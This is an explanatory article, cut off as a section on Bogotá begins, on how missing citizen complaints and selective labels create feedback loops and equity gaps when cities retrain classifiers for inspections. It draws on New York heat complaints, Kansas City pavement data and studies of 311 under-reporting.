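# Missing complaint records, feedback loops and fairness in retrained classifiers

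## Missing complaints and classifiers retrained on their own results

Cities increasingly use machine learning to decide where to send inspectors. The tool is often a classifier, a program that finds patterns in past cases and uses them to sort new ones into categories, such as "probably has a hazard" and "probably does not". The past cases come from two kinds of record. A complaint record is created when someone reports a problem to a public body. An outcome record contains the findings of an inspection, investigation or audit, so it exists only where one took place.

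Both records have systematic gaps, because some people do not report problems and a problem that nobody inspects has no confirmed outcome. Once a classifier's output determines where inspectors go, it also determines which outcomes the city will have when it trains the next version. This is a feedback loop, in which a model's outputs change the data used to train later versions. The effect of missing complaints depends on how the city turns its records into visits. The common worry is that a neighbourhood where people rarely complain will get few inspections, which leads to few confirmed hazards, a low predicted risk and even fewer inspections. This can happen, but the same missing complaints can also produce a gap between neighbourhoods that stays constant, or no gap at all.

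### From a cold apartment to an outcome record

New York's heating complaints are a convenient example because many of the steps are public. From October to May, landlords must heat apartments to 68 degrees Fahrenheit during the day if it is below 55 outside, and to 62 at night. Suppose a boiler fails in January.

The city asks tenants to try the landlord first. If the landlord fixes the boiler, there is no public record of the failure. If not, the tenant can call 311, the city's line for non-emergency services, which passes housing complaints to the Department of Housing Preservation and Development (HPD). City Limits' April 2026 investigation, *How NYC Closed Tens of Thousands of ‘No Heat’ Complaints*, reports that many tenants who call withhold their names for fear of retaliation. Complaints are public, and the landlord receives an automated call whenever a tenant in the building files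 one, so the fear has some basis. The same fear presumably keeps other tenants from calling at all, though nobody has a count of them.

Public-housing tenants' 311 calls go to the housing authority's own ticket system, as City Limits reported in a separate article, so HPD's complaint file contains almost nothing from them. Yet in the winter of 2021–22, nearly two in five public-housing households had a heating breakdown of six hours or more, according to the city housing survey figures in SparkyData's *Not just the cold* (2026).

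According to the NYC Comptroller's *Audit Report on the Department of Housing Preservation and Development* (2015), HPD then gives each complaint a priority (dire, emergency or non-emergency), tries to reach the owner, and calls the tenant. If the tenant says the problem is gone, HPD closes the complaint. If the tenant says it persists, or doesn't answer, HPD sends an inspector. In a flow chart of its enforcement process, HPD (2024) wrote only that an inspector "may inspect".

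Over nine freezing days in January and February 2026, New York City received more than 30,000 heat and hot-water complaints, and its housing department (HPD) marked 58 percent of them as duplicates of an earlier complaint from the same building. When HPD closed the first complaint in such a group, it closed the rest too. It closed nearly 10,000 duplicates after phoning someone in the building, who did not have to be the person who had complained. At one address in Brooklyn, HPD closed a tenant's complaint because a different tenant said the heat was back. After City Limits wrote about the apartment, HPD returned, found a broken radiator and a bedroom below the legal temperature, and issued two violations. Without the news story, the city's data would show only a closed complaint for that hazard.

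Even a visit may yield no finding. During the same cold spell, inspectors could not get into the building or apartment for 3,300 complaints. Tenants may refuse entry, and HPD's *Know Before You Open the Door* (2026), part of a campaign to reassure them, says that inspectors never ask about immigration status. Inspectors closed another 3,800 complaints because the tenant told them in person that the problem was over. They found no violation for 2,000 and issued violations for 1,381. Inspectors therefore made their own finding on roughly 3,400 of more than 30,000 complaints.

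Some of the "no violation" findings are doubtful as well. A tenant organiser told City Limits that landlords, who must get notice of an inspection, turn the heat on for it. The office of NYC Comptroller Brad Lander found that over seven years, an average of 5,325 heat complaints a year, or 3 percent, became violations. Many of the other 97 percent are duplicates or cases where the heat was repaired, the inspector couldn't get in, or the landlord turned the heat on for the inspection, so they shouldn't be treated as false alarms.

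Under a new city policy, from October 2026 inspectors must attempt to visit every apartment with a non-anonymous heat complaint, though repeat complaints from one apartment still count as duplicates (Gonella, 2026, *Mamdani says NYC will investigate every tenant heat complaint starting this October*). The change should raise the inspection probability, the chance that the city picks a case for inspection. It does not directly affect the reporting probability, the chance that anyone reports a real problem.

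### Rubin's three kinds of missing data

The statistician Donald Rubin gave the study of such gaps its basic vocabulary. Rubin (1976), in *Inference and Missing Data*, asked when an analyst may ignore the process that made data go missing and still draw correct conclusions. Textbooks now sort the answers into three categories. (The first of the three names is a later addition: Seaman, Galati and colleagues (2013), in *What Is Meant by "Missing at Random"?*, point out that Rubin did not use it in 1976.)

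Let Y be the indoor temperature that a tenant gives when filing a heat complaint, and let X be everything else the city records about the complaint. Let R equal 1 if Y is on file and 0 if it is blank.

Data are *missing completely at random* if P(R = 1 | X, Y) = P(R = 1), meaning that neither the temperature nor anything else about the case affects the chance of a blank. This would happen if a server fault wiped the temperature from every twentieth complaint. The remaining values would still be a representative sample of all the temperatures.

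Data are *missing at random* if P(R = 1 | X, Y) = P(R = 1 | X). Despite the name, the gaps can be very uneven, as long as recorded information accounts for the unevenness. Suppose people who phone leave the temperature blank more often than people who use the website, but within each channel, blanks are equally common for cold and warm apartments. The city knows who phoned, so it can estimate temperatures separately for each channel and combine them according to each channel's share of complaints.

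Data are *missing not at random* if the chance of a blank depends on Y itself even after the analyst accounts for X. Suppose the coldest apartments belong to the most negligent landlords, whose tenants are the most afraid to report the temperature in writing. Then the lowest temperatures go missing, and the average recorded temperature is too high in every channel and neighbourhood.

Rubin's main result was that an analyst using likelihood or Bayesian methods may ignore the missingness process if the second condition holds, along with a technical condition on the model's parameters. This result does not extend to the third category. Rubin required the second condition to hold only for the pattern of gaps that actually occurred, whereas most later work, including *A mechanistic characterization of missingness at random* (Mathur, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), requires it to hold for every pattern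 that could have occurred. The formulas above follow the later definition.

Which category a dataset falls into depends on what else the city has recorded, because Mathur and colleagues define the last two categories relative to a chosen set of variables. If the city also recorded each landlord's history of evicting people who complain, and that history fully explained the blanks, the third case would turn into the second. Mathur and colleagues show that adding variables can also backfire, although standard advice often favors including every available column. Even a fully recorded extra variable can create a new dependence between the missing values and whether they are missing.

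The city also cannot settle the question by studying its own records. *Graphical Models for Processing Missing Data* (2018) states that it is untestable whether data are missing at random in Rubin's sense. The evidence that would decide it is missing, so someone has to go and measure the temperature.

Public housing is hard to place in this scheme. Complaints from there are missing because of who owns the building, which the city knows, so the gap looks like the milder second kind. But almost no cases from public housing are recorded, so an analyst has little to scale up. For their results, Mathur and colleagues assume that every kind of case has at least some chance of a complete record, and here the chance is close to zero.

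### Gaps that nothing marks

A missing temperature reading leaves a visible blank in a record, but an unreported hazard leaves no record at all. Goel, Amayuelas and colleagues (2020), in *The Importance of Modeling Data Missingness in Algorithmic Fairness*, distinguish datasets that lack only the outcome for some cases from datasets that lack whole cases, and regard missing cases as the bigger problem. A city's data has both kinds of gap. The city knows the address and date of an uninspected complaint but not whether the hazard was real, and it doesn't know that an unreported hazard exists.

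An analyst can try to repair this by listing every apartment in the city and marking those with a complaint 1 and the rest 0. This leaves no blanks, but a 0 may mean either that the apartment is warm or that it is freezing and the tenant kept quiet, and the list doesn't show which. The missing complaints are also of Rubin's third kind, because the chance of a record depends on whether the heat works, which is what the record is about. For example, the chance might be 0 for tenants with working heat and 0.6 for tenants without it.

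*The Impact of Differential Feature Under-reporting on Algorithmic Fairness* (Akpinar, Lipton and Chouldechova, 2024) examines the same problem in the inputs to risk models. For example, American agencies often have records of treatment paid for by public insurance but not by private insurance, so a privately insured patient with ten doctor's visits may appear in the data with zero. The usual remedies are to drop incomplete rows, fill in estimates or reweight the complete cases, but all of these require knowing which entries are missing. Akpinar and colleagues show that, without that knowledge, these remedies generally fail to remove the unfairness. In theory, this kind of under-reporting can narrow the gap between groups in how often a model selects them, but in their experiments on real data it usually widened the gap.

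They also point out that under-reporting does harm both when the model learns from the faulty inputs and when it makes predictions from them. This applies directly to complaint counts. Giving the model the correct weights therefore doesn't fix the problem, and in some of their experiments it made the results less fair.

### Labels, training rounds and the equity gap

To train a classifier, an analyst labels each past case with the answer the program should learn to give. Kontokosta, Hong and Korsberg (2017), in *Equity in 311 Reporting*, did this for New York apartment buildings. They labeled a building 1 if HPD had issued it a heat or hot-water violation at any time in the heating seasons from 2013 to 2016, and 0 otherwise. About 5 percent of buildings were labeled 1. The inputs were facts about each building and its management, such as age, boiler type, property value and ownership. The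 classifier predicted violations for the following winter in 19,317 buildings from which nobody had complained.

That number suggests that many complaints are missing, but it is hard to know how many. The classifier was right about 75 percent of the time, so some of those buildings were probably fine. There is also an error in the other direction, because violations are outcome records but HPD's inspectors mostly go where somebody has complained. A cold building where no tenant complained would have been labeled 0, and the classifier would have learned to treat similar buildings as safe.

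Kontokosta and colleagues trained their classifier once, but a city that relies on one will retrain it. A training round is one cycle of training the classifier, sending out inspectors, recording what they find and training again. From the second round on, labels exist only for cases that an earlier decision selected. Researchers call these selective labels.

What should a city measure to find out whether this treats groups fairly? The measure here is the equity gap: the difference, or the ratio, between groups in the share of real problems that receive action. That share is a product. If residents of a district report a fraction *r* of their hazards, and the city inspects a fraction *q* of what they report, then inspectors reach *r* × *q* of the hazards. When the city inspects the same fraction *q* of complaints in districts A and B, the gap is

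*q* × (*r*<sub>A</sub> − *r*<sub>B</sub>),

and the ratio between the districts is simply *r*<sub>A</sub> / *r*<sub>B</sub>. An auditor who starts from the complaint file can compare only the two values of *q*. They match, and the auditor finds nothing wrong.

The share of true cases that a classifier picks out is its true-positive rate. Fairness researchers call equal true-positive rates across groups equality of opportunity (Bhatti, Sandrock and Nienkemper-Swanepoel, 2025, *The Influence of Missing Data Mechanisms and Simple Missing Data Handling Techniques*). Kallus and Zhou (2018), in *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data*, compute the difference in true-positive rates between groups both among the cases in the dataset and in the whole population the policy will affect. An analyst can adjust a classifier until the difference in the dataset is exactly zero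 and still have a large difference in the population, which Kallus and Zhou call residual unfairness.

In a simulation of 100,000 loan applicants, past lenders had screened the two groups differently, and only approved applicants had a repayment record. A classifier adjusted to be fair among approved applicants always held the disadvantaged group to a stricter threshold than one adjusted on all applicants. Kallus and Zhou prove that, under certain conditions on how the earlier screening worked, the unfairness that remains after such an adjustment falls on the same group that the screening had hurt. Goel and colleagues prove that in this kind of lending data, group error rates calculated naively from the recorded cases stay wrong however many cases there are.

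### Two districts, three ways to share out inspections

A small example shows how much depends on the allocation rule. Two districts, North and South, each have 1,000 new hazards in every round. Residents report a hazard with probability 0.6 in North and 0.3 in South, so the city receives 600 complaints from one and 300 from the other. It can afford 450 inspections, and every inspection of a complaint confirms a hazard. (New York's figures show how generous that last assumption is, but it keeps the arithmetic clean.)

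| Inspections in proportion to | Round 1 (North/South) | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Real hazards inspected in round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints | 300/150 | 300/150 | 300/150 | 300/150 | 30% / 15% |
| Complaints × last round's confirmed hazards | 300/150 | 360/90 | 400/50 | about 424/26 | about 42% / 3% |
| Complaints ÷ reporting probability | 225/225 | 225/225 | 225/225 | 225/225 | 22.5% / 22.5% |

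Under the plain rule, inspectors visit half of all complaints in each district. The gap in visit rates between North and South is zero per complaint but 15 percentage points per real hazard, and a hazard in North is twice as likely to get a visit. South is badly served even without a feedback loop. The gap is the same in every round because complaints are the only input and they do not change.

The second rule has no confirmed hazards to use in round 1, so it starts from the same 300 and 150 visits. From round 2, it multiplies complaints by the hazards confirmed in the previous round. North has twice as many of each in round 2, so it gets four times as many visits as South, 360 against 90. Those visits supply the confirmed hazards for the next round, so the ratio rises to 8 and then to 16. South's residents are no less likely to complain in round 4 than in round 1, but the rule counts the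 same difference in reporting again each round.

The rule rewards districts where complaints have proved genuine, which might sound sensible, but the number of confirmed hazards mostly reflects the number of inspectors. If the city had multiplied by confirmed hazards *per inspection*, that rate would have been 100 percent in both districts and the split would have stayed at 300 and 150.

An auditor with the complaint file would catch this problem, because by round 4 inspectors visit about 71 percent of North's complaints and 9 percent of South's. With only the outcome records, the auditor would miss it, because every visit in either district still finds a hazard.

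The third rule divides each district's complaints by its reporting probability. Both 600 / 0.6 and 300 / 0.3 equal 1,000, so each district gets 225 visits and the equity gap disappears. This method, inverse-probability weighting, counts each record in inverse proportion to its chance of having entered the file. But the rule looks very unfair when measured per complaint, because inspectors visit 75 percent of South's complaints and 37.5 percent of North's. The auditor who passed the first rule would flag this one for favouritism.

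In all three cases, the same 400 hazards in North and 700 in South go unreported, and inspectors confirm 450 hazards in total. But one rule keeps the gap constant, one makes it grow and one removes it.

Weighting is limited even here, because it only moves inspectors between complaints that people did make and finds none of the 1,100 hazards that nobody reported. With more than 600 inspections, an equal split would also give South more than 300 visits, but South has only 300 complaints. The city could then keep the shares equal only by leaving inspectors idle or by sending some where nobody has complained.

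The harder problem is that the city has to know the reporting probabilities, 0.6 in North and 0.3 in South. Its file contains 600 complaints from North and 300 from South, but it would contain the same numbers if residents of both districts reported with probability 0.6 and South had 500 hazards instead of 1,000. In that case the plain rule would be fair, because inspectors would reach 30 percent of hazards in each district. If the city corrected for under-reporting in South anyway, inspectors would reach 45 percent of hazards there and 22.5 percent in North. Liu, Bhandaram and Garg (2022) prove in *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing* that, in their model of how residents report problems, no analysis that discards duplicate reports can distinguish the two situations.

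## Kansas City and New York: measuring the complaints nobody makes

To estimate the reporting probability, a city needs evidence beyond the number of complaints. In Kansas City, Missouri, researchers compared street complaints with pavement scores that city staff had recorded whether or not anyone complained. In New York and Chicago, another group used repeat reports of the same problem, which analysts often discard.

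### Bad pavement and few complaints

Kansas City's public works department inspects its streets by eye and gives each segment a score from 0, for a street that needs rebuilding, to 100, for one that is newly paved. Kontokosta and Hong (2021), in *Bias in smart city governance*, set the scores of 29,884 segments against 47,952 complaints about street conditions from 2014 to 2017. They laid a grid of 500-metre squares over the city and calculated how many complaints each square should have produced, given its pavement:

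*E* = *u* × (100 − *S*) / 100 × *L* × *H*

Here *S* is the square's average pavement score, *L* its miles of street and *H* its number of parcels, or plots of land. The constant *u* is the citywide average number of complaints per street mile per parcel, 0.0036. A square is "over-reporting" if the ratio of its actual complaints to *E* is above 1 and "under-reporting" if it is below.

Suppose a square has 2 miles of street, 500 parcels and a pavement score of 50. The formula gives 0.0036 × 0.5 × 2 × 500 = 1.8 expected complaints. If residents made one complaint, the ratio of actual to expected complaints is 0.56, which counts as under-reporting. With a pavement score of 75, the expected number would fall to 0.9, and the same complaint would count as over-reporting.

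Kontokosta and Hong found 583 over-reporting squares and 407 under-reporting ones. Pavement in the over-reporting squares scored 68.27 on average. The paper gives the average for the under-reporting squares as 48.00 in the text and 43.00 in a table, and does not explain the difference. Even the smaller gap, about 20 points, amounts to two years of wear by the city's maintenance standards.

Some of this gap follows from the formula. As the example shows, bad pavement raises the expected number of complaints and so pushes a square into the under-reporting group. But the formula includes nothing about who lives in a square, and the residents of the two groups differ greatly. Median household income was $35,626 in the under-reporting squares and $76,768 in the over-reporting ones. The population was 55 percent Black in the first group and 11 percent in the second, and the poverty rates were 26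 and 8 percent. Residents of the under-reporting squares were also less satisfied with street maintenance (2.15 against 2.91 on a five-point scale), so indifference doesn't seem to explain why they complained less.

As published, the formula multiplies the citywide average by a fraction that is below 1 for any street with a score above zero. A square whose residents complain at exactly the average rate therefore has more complaints than expected, which puts it above the dividing line of 1 and counts it as over-reporting. This does not affect the squares' ranking, but it means that 583 and 407 are not reliable counts of the neighbourhoods that complain too much and too little.

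The method also assumes that complaints are proportional to how far a street's pavement score falls below 100, so a street that scores 40 should draw twice as many as one that scores 70. It assumes that people mostly report problems near home, and it uses parcels as a stand-in for households, although an apartment block may occupy a single parcel. The pavement scores date from 2018, after the complaints. If the city resurfaced streets because people complained about them, those streets would have scored well in 2018, and the original complaints would look excessive. The study uses no earlier scores that could rule this out.

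Differences in timing can invalidate such a comparison. Data-Smart City Solutions' *When Residents and Algorithms See Different Problems* compared 14 years of 311 reports from Jamaica Plain, a Boston neighbourhood, with a single scan of its streets by a vehicle with cameras and laser sensors. Only 7.9 percent of a sample of reports had a detected defect within 50 metres. This low overlap is poor evidence of under-reporting, because most of the detected defects were cracks, which residents seldom report, and the city had presumably fixed many of the reported problems years before the scan.

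### Sharing out 1,665 pothole repairs

In 2017, residents of Kansas City's over-reporting squares made about ten times as many pothole complaints per street mile per parcel as residents of the under-reporting squares (0.058 against 0.0056). After a complaint, the median repair took four days in both groups. An auditor who checked only how fast the city answers complaints would have found equal treatment, like the auditor who approved the plain rule in the North and South example.

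Kontokosta and Hong then calculated where about 1,665 repairs would go under three allocation methods. The first allocates repairs by pothole complaints, and the second by pavement scores. The third also uses pothole complaints, but multiplies each square's count by the ratio of its expected to actual street complaints, so a complaint from an under-reporting square counts for more.

| | Poorest quarter | Second | Third | Richest quarter |
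|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median income | $25,738 | $42,977 | $59,492 | $97,885 |
| Average pavement score | 49.76 | 48.94 | 54.31 | 59.23 |
| Repairs by complaints | 413 | 453 | 397 | 401 |
| Repairs by pavement score | 543 | 425 | 378 | 319 |
| Repairs by adjusted complaints | 626 | 395 | 323 | 320 |

If the city followed complaints alone, the poorest quarter of neighbourhoods would get 25 percent of the repairs, compared with 33 percent under the pavement scores and 38 percent under the adjusted complaints. The second-poorest quarter would get the most repairs under complaints alone, both in total and per mile of street, so following them would not simply favour the rich.

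The city's actual repairs matched none of these calculations. Repairs per mile in 2017 were lowest in the richest quarter and highest in the third.

Kontokosta and Hong recommend the adjusted method because scoring streets by eye is slow and expensive, while complaints arrive every day. This advantage may be smaller than it looks. If pothole complaints make up the same share of street complaints everywhere, the complaint counts cancel out and leave only the expected number, which comes from the pavement score, the street length and the parcel count. The city would then still be allocating repairs by pavement survey. The method is useful to the extent that recent pothole complaints depart from a neighbourhood's usual pattern. It also can't correct the count in a square where nobody has complained about a pothole, because multiplying zero still gives zero.

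It is also hard to apply one correction per neighbourhood to every type of complaint. Richer neighbourhoods were more inclined to contact the city about public infrastructure, but poorer neighbourhoods were more inclined to do so about code enforcement, which deals with badly kept property. Kontokosta and Hong suggest that people who live among serious hazards save their complaints for those rather than report potholes.

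The study measures the inclination to make contact as the percentage of complaints that concern an issue, so the reversal does not show that poorer residents report a larger fraction of their property problems. Fewer complaints about streets raise the percentage about everything else, and poorer neighbourhoods had more bad property to complain about. Still, a city that applied a correction based on street complaints to property complaints could easily send inspectors to the wrong places.

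### What a second report adds

Kansas City had an independent survey of its streets, but few cities have one for fallen branches or blocked drains. Without such a survey, a city cannot work out the reporting rate from the number of reported incidents alone, and the proof by Liu and colleagues shows why. Suppose hazards occur at a rate of Λ per month, each one stays open for a time *T*, and residents report an open hazard at a rate of λ per day. If reports arrive independently and at a steady average rate (a Poisson process), the chance that a hazard gets at least one report before it ends is 1 − e<sup>−λ*T*</sup>. The city therefore learns of

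Λ × (1 − e<sup>−λ*T*</sup>)

hazards per month. This is one number with two unknowns in it, even if the city knows *T*.

In the earlier example, South's 300 reported hazards could mean 1,000 hazards with a reporting probability of 0.3, or 500 with a probability of 0.6. If the city also keeps repeat reports and every hazard stays open equally long, an analyst can use the repeats to tell these cases apart. A reporting probability of 0.3 implies an average of 0.357 reports per hazard, counting hazards that get none, and a probability of 0.6 implies 0.916. So 1,000 hazards would bring in about 357 reports, including 57 repeats, and 500 hazards would bring in about 458, including 158 repeats. An analyst who deletes the repeats to avoid double counting loses this information.

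Real hazards do not all stay open equally long, and the city doesn't know when they began. Liu and colleagues deal with this by starting the clock at the first report, when the city first knows that the hazard exists. They stop it at the inspection, the work order or 100 days, whichever comes first. Then they count the reports that arrive within this window, leaving out the first one. The simplest estimate of the reporting rate is the number of later reports divided by the total time observed:

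λ̂ = Σ*M* / Σ(*e* − *s*)

where *M* is the number of later reports about an incident, and *s* and *e* are the start and end of its window.

In an example with three fallen branches, inspectors reach the first 10 days after its first report, and one more report arrives in the meantime. They reach the second after 4 days, with no further reports, and the third after 6 days, with one. That makes 2 later reports in 20 days, or 0.1 per day. The average delay between a branch falling and its first report is then 1 / 0.1 = 10 days.

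Reports made after the first one can show how long the first one took, because a Poisson process is memoryless. The chance of a report in the next hour is the same whether the branch fell a minute ago or someone called about it yesterday, so the wait for the second report follows the same distribution as the wait for the first.

Small changes to the window can ruin the estimate. If the analyst counted the first reports too, the three branches would give 5 reports in 20 days and a delay of only 4 days. Ending each window at the last report is also wrong, because a branch with no repeats would then contribute no time. Liu and colleagues simulated a city with a true reporting rate of 2. Their method gave estimates between 2.00 and 2.04, while ending windows at the last report gave between 8.6 and 9.0. Counting reported incidents gave between 1.2 and 6.0, depending on how common the simulated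 hazards were. The method still allows the city to inspect sooner when more people call, because the window's end can depend on reports already received, but not on later ones.

### Street trees in New York

Liu and colleagues applied this to reports about street trees that New York's Department of Parks and Recreation received from mid-2017 to mid-2020. After cleaning the data, they had 81,638 incidents. They fitted a regression in which the reporting rate depends on the type of problem, the inspector's risk score, the tree's size and condition, and the location. This let them compare similar incidents in different places.

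For a dangerous tree in poor condition with the highest risk score, the estimated average delay before the first report was 2.2 days in Manhattan and 4.3 in Queens. In the same two boroughs, the delay was about 16 and 31 days for illegal damage to a tree, and about 111 and 221 days for problems with roots, sewers or sidewalks. The differences were larger across census tracts, which are areas of a few thousand people. Residents of downtown Manhattan reported incidents at three times the rate of residents of Queens, even after adjustment for incident type. Tracts with more white residents, higher incomes and denser populations had higher reporting rates.

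Manhattan had the fewest reports per incident of any borough, averaging 1.12 compared with 1.31 in Queens. But inspectors reached incidents in Manhattan in a median of 2.25 days, compared with 5.5 in Queens, so second reports had less time to arrive. A count of duplicates that ignored this difference in time would have ranked Manhattan last.

The gap between Manhattan and Queens depends heavily on one modelling choice. Most incidents get no second report, and their share is larger than a simple Poisson model predicts. The main model therefore assumes that a fixed share of incidents, estimated at 66 percent, can never get one, perhaps because the problem is a personal request or because officials have marked the spot as already reported. When Liu and colleagues dropped this assumption, the other coefficients kept roughly the same pattern, but Manhattan's fell from 0.438 to −0.081. Its reporting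 rate was then only about 3 percent higher than that of Queens, instead of twice as high. Neither model predicted the number of reports very well, and their accuracy was similar (correlations of 0.12 and 0.13). The twofold difference between Manhattan and Queens is therefore much less secure than the finding that people report dangerous trees sooner than lifted sidewalks, which both models support.

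A second test used 949,352 requests to Chicago's transportation and water departments from 2019 to 2022. People again reported urgent problems faster, with open fire hydrants reported fastest, and reporting rates varied widely across the city. As in New York, denser areas reported faster and areas with more Black residents reported more slowly, but some other demographic patterns differed.

Liu and colleagues also tried a simpler method, a rough equivalent of the Kansas City approach, that divides the number of reported tree incidents by the number of street trees. Tracts with more incidents per tree had, if anything, slightly lower estimated reporting rates. Tree counts are a cruder measure of need than pavement scores because they don't reflect the trees' condition. Even so, a city that picked the wrong measure of need could send its extra inspectors to the neighbourhoods that already report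 the most.

### A storm with a known start time

Nobody usually knows when a branch fell, but Tropical Storm Isaias hit New York around noon on August 4, 2020. The Parks Department received 15,266 requests that day, up from about 200 on a normal day. Liu and colleagues took noon as the starting time for every tree incident first reported in the next ten days and compared the actual reporting delays with their model's estimates.

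Across 30 groups of incidents, sorted by estimated delay, the average estimated and actual delays had a correlation of 0.88. For single incidents, the correlation was only 0.20, about what one would expect if chance largely determines who walks past a fallen branch and when. The estimates are good enough for comparing places and kinds of incident, but poor for judging how long a particular branch has been on the ground.

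The storm test includes only incidents that somebody reported within ten days, so it can't confirm the estimates for problems with delays of 100 days or more. It also can't show how many branches nobody ever reported.

The Parks Department, where one of the paper's authors worked, had a practical interest in the results. For the highest-risk incidents, the median time from occurrence to repair, including the estimated reporting delay, was about 2 days in Manhattan and 14 in Queens. The city's response times accounted for part of the difference. In the Bronx, residents reported dangerous trees quickly but the city was slow to deal with them, so a campaign to encourage more reports there would not have addressed the main problem.

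Liu and colleagues proposed that the department rank incidents by when they probably happened instead of when someone reported them, put more resources into neighbourhoods with long reporting delays, and inspect some of those neighbourhoods without waiting for reports. They wrote that the department was "actively considering" these steps.

Liu and Garg (2024), in *Redesigning Service Level Agreements*, then studied how the department could divide its inspectors among the boroughs. In simulations with the city's data, they found divisions that were more efficient and more equal than the existing one. But they measured response times from when a problem was reported. They note that a city could add estimated reporting delays to these times if it wanted to equalise the whole wait, from when a branch falls to when the damage is repaired.

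The method requires independent reports, so it suits potholes and trees, which strangers pass separately. Liu and colleagues say it does not easily handle private problems such as bed bugs in an apartment, where the people who might report are likely to talk to each other. A broken boiler poses the same difficulty, since neighbours may agree that one of them will call, or that all of them will. Researchers therefore need another approach for cold apartments that nobody reports to New York's housing department. *Estimating Reporting Bias in 311 Complaint Data* (Boxer, Hong and colleagues, 2025) presents methods developed specifically for heat and hot water.

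### Using the neighbours

Duplicate reports show how fast people report the incidents that the city knows about, but not where the unreported ones are. For floods, the surrounding area provides a clue. Water seldom stops at the boundary of a census tract, so a tract with no flood reports has probably flooded too if all the tracts around it have reports.

Agostini, Pierson and Garg built a model on this idea in *A Bayesian Spatial Model to Correct Under-Reporting in Urban Crowdsourcing* (2024). In the model, each New York tract either floods or does not, and its chance of flooding rises with the number of flooded neighbours. The probability that a flooded tract produces a report depends on its population, income, racial composition and other characteristics. For Hurricane Ida in September 2021, they estimated that each neighbour that was flooded rather than dry multiplied a tract's odds of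 flooding by about 1.8 (their spatial parameter was 0.15, and e<sup>4 × 0.15</sup> ≈ 1.8).

The reporting probability determines how much the absence of a report should count. If neighbouring tracts suggest a 50 percent chance of flooding in a tract and its residents report 80 percent of floods, the absence of a report lowers the chance to 0.1 / 0.6, or about 17 percent. If residents report only 20 percent of floods, it lowers the chance to 0.4 / 0.9, or about 44 percent. An agency that treats a tract without reports as dry therefore makes a much bigger mistake when the reporting rate is 20 percent.

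Agostini and colleagues fitted the model to roughly the first four hours of reports after Ida and predicted which tracts would report floods over the following week. They measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a tract that reported above one that did not, where guessing scores 0.5. Their model scored 0.680, compared with 0.647 for a rule based on how many neighbouring tracts had reported. A version that gave every tract the same reporting probability scored 0.682, so allowing for demographic differences in reporting did not improve the predictions on this test.

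That is less damaging than it sounds, because the test used later reports, which have the same gaps as the earlier ones. The test gives a model no credit for correctly identifying a flooded tract where nobody calls. In simulations where Agostini and colleagues knew which tracts had flooded, and where reporting varied with demographics, the full model scored 0.642 and the version that assumed equal reporting scored 0.520. So the correction works if its assumptions hold, but the city's reports cannot establish that they do.

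The choice between the two versions changed who would get help. Agostini and colleagues supposed that the city could inspect 100 tracts with no reports, and chose those with the highest estimated chance of flooding. With the full model, the shares of non-white residents and of residents without a high school degree in the inspected tracts came closer to their shares of the population. This does not prove that inspectors would find more floods. Another model also came close to the population shares, mainly because it picked tracts nearly at random. Flooding is not distributed in proportion to population, so a list of tracts that looks fair still needs checking on the ground.

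The model assumes that every flood report is genuine, and that all tracts have the same underlying chance of flooding apart from the influence of their neighbours. But some tracts are larger or lie lower than others, and Agostini and colleagues acknowledge that the model can mistake such differences for differences in reporting. Across three storms, they estimated that white residents' reporting probability was on average 24 percent higher than Black residents', 18 percent higher than Hispanic residents' and 12 percent higher than Asian residents'.

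### Adding inspections that nobody requested

Inspections give more direct evidence of what happened in a place than neighbouring tracts do, provided that the inspections were not prompted by complaints. *Urban Incident Prediction with Graph Neural Networks* (Balachandar, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2025) combines 9.6 million New York complaints of 139 types with 1.04 million inspection ratings, which cover only five of the types: streets, parks, rodents, food businesses and consumer complaints. Its graph neural network, a program that learns about each tract partly from the tracts next to it, estimates the true condition of a place and, separately, how likely residents are to report it.

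The city's rodent file doesn't distinguish routine visits from responses to 311 calls, so Balachandar and colleagues had to use some guesswork to exclude complaint-driven inspections. They kept an inspection only if inspectors had visited many other buildings in the same tract that week. If many complaint-driven visits passed this filter, the supposedly neutral ratings would have some of the same gaps as the complaints.

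The combined model's estimates had a correlation of 0.53 with later inspection ratings, compared with 0.10 for a model trained on complaints alone. The complaints-only model was much better at predicting future complaints (0.54 against 0.24), so a city that tests its classifier on held-out complaints could choose a model that is nearly useless for finding bad conditions.

Most of the improvement came from the inspections. When Balachandar and colleagues removed more and more of the ratings, complaints about rodents helped make up for the missing ones. For the other four types, complaints carried little information about the ratings and added almost nothing.

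For the 134 types with no inspection ratings, the model uses the average reporting pattern of the five types that have them. The Kansas City results make this hard to rely on, since the relationship between income and making contact changed direction between streets and property. The average pattern might hold for a type that resembles one of the five. But because the other types have no ratings, Balachandar and colleagues could test this only on simulated data, in which reporting behaved as the model assumes.

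The three New York studies use different evidence and mostly examine different problems, but all find higher reporting in tracts with higher incomes and more white residents. That agreement is more persuasive than any single estimate. The results differ for renters' neighbourhoods, which report more in the tree study and the combined model but less in the flood study. A city could reasonably use these results to decide where to look for missing complaints, but it would have less justification for applying one study's coefficients as corrections to another kind of complaint.

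### From a missing report to a retrained model

The studies by Kontokosta and Hong and by Liu and colleagues are evidence that complaints go missing unevenly. That unevenness is enough to produce the constant gap between North and South under the plain allocation rule. Neither study involved retraining a classifier, so they are not evidence that the gap grows from one training round to the next.

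Complaint data can still, in principle, be corrected before a model uses it. Surveys that ask people about crimes they did not report can serve the same purpose as pavement scores. *Scaling the Queue* (2026), on the triage of New York building complaints, suggests using duplicate reports to correct the equity term in its model's reward.

However, duplicates may not stay independent of the model. New York's Parks Department marks them only for incidents it has inspected, which was 63 percent of requests in the tree data. Liu and colleagues argue that this does little harm because they have nearly the same information about each incident as the officials who choose what to inspect, so they can adjust for those choices. That argument would need rechecking if a classifier made the choices. Neighbourhoods it ranked low would get fewer inspections and therefore fewer marked duplicates, leaving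 the city with the least evidence about reporting where it most needed a correction. Chicago avoids this problem by marking duplicates whether or not anyone has inspected the incident.

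## Bogotá: crime forecasts trained only on victims' reports

Some police departments send patrols to places where software forecasts crime. Critics showed that such software could concentrate patrols in Oakland's minority neighbourhoods if it learned from drug arrests. In reply, PredPol, one of the largest American vendors, said it used no data on arrests, drug offences or traffic citations, and Azavea, which made a rival product called HunchLab, said its crime data came from victims' reports. The reply has some merit, because officers choose where to make arrests but not which crimes victims report, though victims' reports also have gaps.

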